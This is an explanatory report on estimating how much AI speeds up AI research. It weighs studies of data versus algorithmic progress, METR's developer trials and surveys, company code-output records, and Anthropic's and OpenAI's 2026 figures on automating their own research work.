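The other possible answer is that developers have improved the data more than the algorithms, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now process text heavily and generate some of it with other models to teach particular skills. Millidge also thinks that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, because reinforcement learning now works and developers have new model designs.

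In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the relative importance of data and methods directly. They trained small models on every combination of open training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is only a third of the product of the two separate reductions.

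Patel and Han warn that filtered data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from huge amounts of mediocre text. They also think the main benefit of better designs has been to make very large training runs possible, which a comparison at a small, fixed budget can't show.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is less convinced that data quality explains so much. He studied the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest METR used to compare AI agents with people. Contestants all use the same data and nearly the same model size, so their gains come from training methods. He estimated that these methods had reduced the computing power needed by about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 in 2019. Adding a rough tenfold gain from data over the whole period raised the total to 2.2-fold a year. But some of that tenfold gain came from using data better. OpenAI had probably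 trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and more text with fewer repeats would have helped even if the text was no better.

Gundlach also compared his result with the earlier experiments, which imply a gain of 1.58-fold a year at a similar scale. The two rates are almost identical but cover different periods. Over the years they share, 2019 to 2023, the speedrun suggests a total gain of 6.8-fold and the experiments only 2.9-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's improvements wouldn't work in larger models and that contestants tuned others to the contest's target. The experiments may also have missed some useful methods.

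Better data counts as software progress even when a developer buys it, so even a correct estimate of software efficiency would not measure how productive a laboratory's researchers are. One data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in a year, according to Ho. AI could still speed up work on data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could easily test different ways of filtering data and keep whichever worked best.

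### Where the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods in small models, same data | 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Methods and data in small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods, with compute growing over time | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress among models of all sizes | 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
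| Ho and colleagues | Software of the most capable models | to 2025 | 6× |
| Scher | Cheapest way to reach an existing score | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Much of this spread comes from different definitions. Gundlach's 1.6-fold estimate excludes better data and anything that works only at scale, while Scher's 16- to 60-fold estimate includes both, along with distillation and reasoning training, so both could be right. It would be a mistake to use Scher's figure to predict how fast the frontier would advance with fixed compute, or Gundlach's to predict how soon a small developer could match today's best model.

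Some estimates disagree even when they use the same definitions. For small models, Patel and Han found that methods alone produced a 1.24-fold saving each year, while Gundlach found 1.6-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to total savings of 3.7-fold and about 17-fold. The two sources also disagree about whether data or methods contributed more. At the frontier, the biggest unresolved question is how much capability an extra unit of compute adds, because plausible values put compute's share of recent progress between a third and four-fifths.

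### Missing figures for closed models

Any such split requires knowing each model's training compute, which the companies behind the leading closed models often don't publish. Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for proprietary models. Scher left out models without reasonably good estimates, including OpenAI's o1. He thought o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case including it would have made his trend less steep.

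Distillation causes a similar problem. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't confirm this. If so, counting only the compute for o3's own training would make its software look better than it was. Figures for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining are even scarcer, although many recent gains have come from this training.

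For a 2026 release, these gaps can be larger than the gain under study. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The whole difference could be explained by 2.2 times as much training compute using Ho and colleagues' average k, or 1.6 times as much using Cunningham and colleagues' steeper value. If both models used the same compute, better software would have to explain all of it. Even a threefold error in estimated training compute would shift about 4.4 points between compute and software, equal to nearly four months of progress at the recent rate.

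## Studies of how much AI speeds up developers and researchers

Even complete figures on training compute would not show how much of the improvement in methods came from AI assistance. Researchers can also measure how much more people get done when they use AI. Most of the evidence is about programmers, because programming leaves detailed records and takes up much of an AI researcher's time.

### The 2025 trial

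*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without AI. The programmers defined the tasks before the coin toss because AI can inflate simpler measures of output, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing or by leading people to split one job into several.

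The measure was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 minutes with it. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.)

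The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. They warned against applying the result to newer projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

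The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the longest time horizons METR measured grew about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters, since much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

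| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the returning programmers' result means that a task that would take them 100 minutes without AI took 82 minutes with it. But both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the results poor evidence of the true speedup, which it thinks is probably larger.

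The main problem is that people increasingly refuse to work without AI. Some programmers turned down METR's trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to accept the restriction.

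In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time for eight of them by 10% and reduces the other two to 12 minutes each. All ten then take 14.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of a trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the tasks that stayed in the trial and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If programmers can partly predict where AI will help, withholding those tasks from the trial will lower the average speed-up measured.

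The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks so he wouldn't have to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended ones, which were harder to describe in advance.

Task times were also hard to measure because some programmers started an unrelated task while an AI agent worked on the first, and couldn't easily say how long either had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering paying participants more, setting fixed tasks, or randomly assigning each person to use AI on all tasks or none. The last option would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

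This bias makes it hard to compare successive models. The better a model is, the more tasks people will hold back from the trial, so a series of trials could show a constant effect even if the true effect was growing.

### What people say about their own productivity

A survey doesn't require people to work without AI, but it relies on respondents' judgement. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

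To estimate AI's effect on speed, METR asked people how much longer their tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. To estimate its effect on value, METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of them, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer for value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

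These answers differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend her whole 40-hour week on data analysis, which AI doesn't speed up. She now spends 36 hours on analysis and four on a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she could truthfully say she was 3.9 times as fast.

But she would never have spent 120 hours on the website. If the website is worth as much to her project as six hours of analysis, her week is now worth 42 hours of her old work, so AI has raised the value of her output by only 5%.

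METR (2026) expresses this as an inequality, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and the new tasks are those they do with it. In the example, the three uplifts are 1, 1.05 and 3.9. The uplift on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts the full 120 hours the website would take without AI, which nobody would have spent on it. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such jobs "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*.

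The same problem affects estimates based on records of what AI agents did. In an exploratory analysis of such records, METR (2026) treated the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as only a soft upper bound on the true uplift. A tenfold time saving on those tasks doesn't mean a person creates ten times as much value.

One of the survey's value questions also asked about other years. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If respondents exaggerated the first two figures by the same factor, the real multiplier still rose by about 50% between March 2025 and March 2026. But they gave both figures in 2026, so the one for 2025 relies on memory. Such impressions can also be wrong even when they are recent, as in the 2025 trial, where participants reported a gain while AI was slowing them down.

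The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

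### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records can show whether output rose, without relying on anyone's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double their monthly number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main program.

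The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

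He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after the developer adopted it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use had not changed, to remove the effect of company-wide factors such as the target itself. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times, combining a jump of about 12% when a developer started using AI with a larger gain that built up with use.

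Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain, because they treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 as something that would have happened without AI. The evidence that AI helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

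The study also shows how hard it is to credit a gain to one model. Three major Claude models came out during the study, and output rose after each release. But when He and colleagues tested an invented release date in August 2025, they found an effect just as large. Use of AI was rising throughout the company, so they would have found an apparent effect at almost any date.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

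He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on spending. Developers' output rose by 44% in newer projects but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects.

### More code but few more releases

A pull request is only a step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, to measure how much of the gain from AI tools reached finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

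They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. (A commit is a saved set of related changes, usually smaller than a pull request.) Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. With all three, the gains at different stages were:

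| Output | Relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how it is measured. It is more than 1,600% in lines of code but 30% in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

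[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ε is zero, the stage needs both inputs in fixed proportions. The estimate of ε is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

With an illustrative θ of 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase at one stage raises the next by only 24%, and even an unlimited increase would raise it by 26%. Writing code faster therefore soon adds little more unless the tool also helps with the later stages.

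The extra releases may not have reached many users either. New apps became more common on three of the four large app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, the kind that matters most for AI research.

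### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

Kwa estimated that AI has more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code that the company's contributors merge each day. The estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, that AI did not speed up other work, and that researchers divided their time in the way that produced the most research.

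In the simplest version, research output depends on code and other work like this:

output = code^w × other work^(1 − w)

The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI is w. In this model, the best division of time between coding and other work stays the same when coding gets faster, so the amount of other work doesn't change. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M, the researcher's uplift U is M^w. If w is one half and M is 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

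The result depends a good deal on w, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI. Kwa chose its value after asking people what seemed reasonable. The uplift would be 1.87 if w were 30% and 4.29 if it were 70%. For the uplift to be above 2, w must be more than a third.

Kwa then allowed code and other work to be easier or harder to substitute for each other. If AI makes coding g times as fast, the uplift and the growth in code are:

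U = [w × g^(ε − 1) + (1 − w)]^(1/(ε − 1))

M = g^ε / U^(ε − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic has measured g, but M is known, so the two equations can be solved together. When ε is 2 and w is one half, the first becomes U = (g + 1)/2. Putting this into the second and setting M to 8 gives g² = 4g + 4. The solution is g = 4.83, so U is 2.91. Other values of ε give similar uplifts:

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Speed-up in coding (g) | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift (U) |
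|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so part of the eightfold increase comes from the extra hours and the speed-up is smaller. The effects cancel most closely when code output grows about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

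### Fixed proportions and surplus code

The argument fails if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero). Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on each. If writing code took no time, she could spend all 40 hours on other work and do twice as much of it. She would then need only twice as much code, so she would have no reason to produce eight times as much.

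Kwa concludes that the proportions can't be fixed, since Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. This follows only if the extra code contributes to research. If useful code has at most doubled and the rest is surplus, the proportions could still be fixed, and the uplift would be at most 2.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which makes this reply harder to dismiss. With that value, Kwa's equations imply that coding would have to be about 270 times as fast and take up less than 2% of researchers' time. The estimate is for stages of software production, so it may not apply to AI research. But if it is even roughly right there, much of Anthropic's new code probably adds little.

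AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Data from ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial suggest that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the simple estimate of uplift to 2.1. He doubts that wordier code explains much more than this. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it then rose to eight times the baseline without models becoming much wordier.

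Code varies in value, and AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most. When Kwa modelled this on its own, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Adding the correction for wordiness lowered it to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write programs that barely help their work because it has become easy or fun. Kwa has seen this at METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

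His colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, his original 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

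### Why a laboratory speeds up less than its researchers

Even an accurate measure of each researcher's uplift would not give the laboratory's research acceleration, the factor by which its overall rate of progress rises. Suppose a project takes ten days: four of coding, five of running experiments on a cluster of chips and one of deciding what to try. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the project takes 6.5 days, making it 1.54 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would make the project only 1.67 times as fast.

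The researcher's working time falls from five days to 1.5, so she could in principle handle 3.3 times as many projects. The laboratory benefits if some of its chips are idle, because she can then run several projects at once. If all the chips are busy, her new experiments have to wait, and the laboratory completes no more experiments each month than before. It then gains only if she uses the saved time to choose better experiments or reduce the computing time they need.

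Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the combined effect:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 for every researcher makes the laboratory 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling its speed would require an uplift of about 3.5. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 would make the laboratory only about 2.1 times as fast. Kwa thinks this difference between the researchers' uplift and the laboratory's speedup explains why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress, even if its researchers' uplift was above 2.

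In the same formula, tripling a laboratory's compute makes research about 1.64 times as fast. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, so one year's growth in compute could speed up research almost as much as all the AI assistance in his central model. The exponents are rough, and the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing compute. If experiments need a fixed amount of compute, faster researchers would speed up research even less.

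Like compute, judgement can be a bottleneck. A model may write ten versions of an experiment in an afternoon, but someone still has to decide which are worth running and whether to believe the results. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers could produce code much faster than others could review it, so one developer's gain in speed created extra work for reviewers.

These limits also affect how much each new model adds. In the ten-day project, the first AI tool saved 3.5 days by making coding eight times as fast. A successor that doubled coding speed again would save only another quarter of a day, about 4% of the remaining time. If the successor instead coded no faster but chose experiments well enough to make one in five unnecessary, it would save a full day.

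## AI laboratories' own figures on how much of their research AI does

How much a new model speeds up a laboratory depends on which parts of the work it takes over, and only the laboratories have detailed records of that. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures based on their own records.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated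 how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

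For example, a researcher might want to know whether a new way of filtering training data improves a model. At AL3, she would tell Claude which program to write, look at the output and ask for the next step. At AL4, she would ask Claude whether the filter helps, and Claude would write the code, run the comparison and draft a conclusion for her to check. She would still have chosen the question, even though Claude "led" the work.

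In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

A smaller change in what Claude can do could produce such a steep rise. Suppose Claude could do 70% of the steps in every task in February and 80% in August, and the rating changes from "collaborates" to "leads" at 75%. The share of work that Claude leads would jump from zero to 100%, although its contribution to each task had grown by only ten percentage points. Anthropic's figures are less extreme, but with most of the work at AL3, a modest improvement could have moved many tasks past the threshold at once.

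A judge that rates tasks slightly too high could also move many of them from AL3 to AL4. If it overrated both months equally, the trend would be more trustworthy than the 26% figure. People could check the judge's ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. METR has already examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

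The result also depends on which tasks are counted. A list drawn from July 2026 may include jobs that people took on only because Claude had made them easy enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from April, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened otherwise. Including it raises AI's share of the work, even though AI hasn't taken over anything that staff used to do.

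### From a share of work to a change in speed

Even a perfectly accurate index would leave the gain in speed open. Suppose a research group's work took 100 hours before AI: 26 on tasks that Claude now leads, 64 on tasks where it collaborates and ten on everything else. Supervising Claude takes a tenth of the time that the first group of tasks used to take. The overall gain then depends mainly on how much time collaboration saves:

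| Time saved on collaborative tasks | Hours still needed | Increase in the group's speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 1.3× |
| A quarter | 60.6 | 1.7× |
| Half | 44.6 | 2.2× |

All three rows have the same automation index. The true gain could be lower than in the first row if people spend longer directing and checking Claude than they would have spent doing the work, as happened to programmers in METR's 2025 trial. For the laboratory as a whole, Greenblatt's formula with compute unchanged reduces the range from 1.3–2.2 to about 1.2–1.6.

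Anthropic's judgement at the time fits within these limits. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, the company concluded that AI had made its AI research significantly faster but did not think it had doubled the speed. The share of work that AI collaborated on or led, more than 90%, might by itself have suggested a much larger effect.

### Shares of code

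The share of code that AI writes is easier to count. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The gap is hard to interpret because one figure covers merged code and the other covers new code. The companies may also count lines that AI suggests and a person rewrites differently from each other.

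AI's share of code can rise because AI adds code as well as because it replaces human work. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80%. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the human-written 20% would still be 1.6 times the total per engineer in 2024. Claude's share would have to reach 87.5% before human-written code fell to the 2024 total.

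These figures are too rough to show whether people at Anthropic write more code by hand than before, but they show that people could be doing so even if AI writes 80% of the code. Kwa's estimate of uplift avoids this problem because it starts from the growth in total code.

More code also needs more checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If review limits how fast the company can use new code, a model that reviews code better may help more than one that writes a larger share of it.

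The share of code written by AI will also soon become less useful for comparing models, as happens with scores on saturated benchmarks. Once AI writes 80% of the code, the next model can add at most 20 percentage points, however much better it is.

### One programming task for every new model

Anthropic also has a test that avoids most of these difficulties. With each release, it gives the new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result must pass the same correctness checks every time. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

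This is a clean comparison because the starting code, the goal and the checks stay the same, and the result is timed. Nobody has to judge how much Claude contributed, and staff can't change the outcome by handing over harder work. The measure also isn't capped at 100%. If training the small model took an hour with the original code, it would take 20 minutes after Claude Opus 4's changes and a little over one minute after Claude Mythos Preview's. This difference of about 17-fold is unlikely to be chance, but crediting all of it to the models would require knowing that both had the same time, tools and computing power.

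The test covers only the narrow part of research where someone has already set a precise goal and a program can measure success. A 52-fold speed-up is also possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% in the NanoGPT speedrun, whose training program people had already spent years improving. Laboratories have probably made most of the easy improvements to their main training code too, so a model that scores 52 on Anthropic's test won't make the next frontier model 52 times as fast to train.

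The human figure of four is what a person achieves in four to eight hours, and someone with a week might get much further, so the model's figure of 52 does not make it 13 times as good as a human researcher. The result does show that models have become far better at this kind of optimisation.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

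Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64%, a difference of about 17 moments out of 129. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The test does allow comparisons between Claude models, since they all face the same situations, but those comparisons depend on a Claude judge.

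### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system, choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The definition sets no minimum success rate or limit on how often a person may step in, so a system could meet it while failing many tasks or needing a lot of help.

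OpenAI's figures show that its staff have taken up coding agents quickly. By mid-August, the median person in its research organisation used over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, whereas until June they had run for less total time than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. It therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has gained three extra researchers for each one it employs. A single agent running around the clock accounts for three eight-hour days, whether or not it produces anything useful. If a better model finished the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall by half. Raj reports a similar count from Anthropic, of about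 30,000 agents at work at any time on its most-used internal platform, which also measures activity rather than results.

Other OpenAI figures are closer to measuring research output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so better agents don't explain the whole increase. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help have declined, and one team has stopped holding support sessions for researchers, which suggests that agents are solving problems researchers used to take to colleagues.

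OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced using Epoch AI's six-phase classification of research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All categories grew between January and August, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold back the rest.

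OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over the six months OpenAI reported on, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. If agents had succeeded on 40% of such tasks, for instance, they would have completed fewer than 20% of them without help. The tasks of "a few days" in OpenAI's definition are longer still.

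Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This looks much better than OpenAI's figure, but the two can't be used to judge whose models are better at research because the companies define success and group tasks differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the user didn't have to correct Claude, while OpenAI includes tasks in which people stepped in. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, and OpenAI groups them by human working time.

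### Naam's reading of the success rates

Ramez Naam used OpenAI's chart of success rates to challenge the impression of rapid progress. By his reading, the agents' 80% time horizon on real research tasks stayed at roughly 15 minutes from January to July. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour on METR's own test tasks.

OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Under METR's formula, a success curve that passes through 80% at 15 minutes and 46% at about three hours crosses 50% at a little over two hours. This rough estimate is below the 214 minutes METR measured for GPT-5 on METR's own tasks, so Naam's low figure is consistent with the rest of OpenAI's data.

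The claim that the horizon stayed flat is weaker evidence about the models. OpenAI says success rates in the same data "generally increased" across several levels of difficulty. Both descriptions could be right. If success on 15-minute tasks stayed at 80% while success on four-hour tasks rose from 30% to 45%, the 80% horizon would not move, even though the agents had improved at longer work.

OpenAI also found that researchers increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level work. If they chose harder tasks within each time range too, better agents could have the same success rate as before. The success rate could instead overstate progress, because researchers learn which jobs agents handle badly and stop delegating them. Running January's and July's agents on the same set of past research tasks would show whether the agents improved.

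### Engineering and research

Anthropic's strongest example of automated research comes from an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

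*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a test run outside the laboratories. The test gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the research in both cases. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and researchers may be hard to satisfy on questions they have already answered. The result is still a useful contrast with Anthropic's experiment, whose agents had to improve a numerical score. These agents had to convince experts that they had learned something worth knowing.

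The work in both studies could score highly on an automation index because agents did most of it from start to finish. The index would also need to record whether anyone could use the results.

### Metrics that could fill the gaps

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. They recommend using several together, since each has its own weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures that at least partly match some of them:

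| Proposed metric | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Anthropic's training-code task |
| Staff views on productivity | Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff, with a median gain of four times |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI's finding that planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
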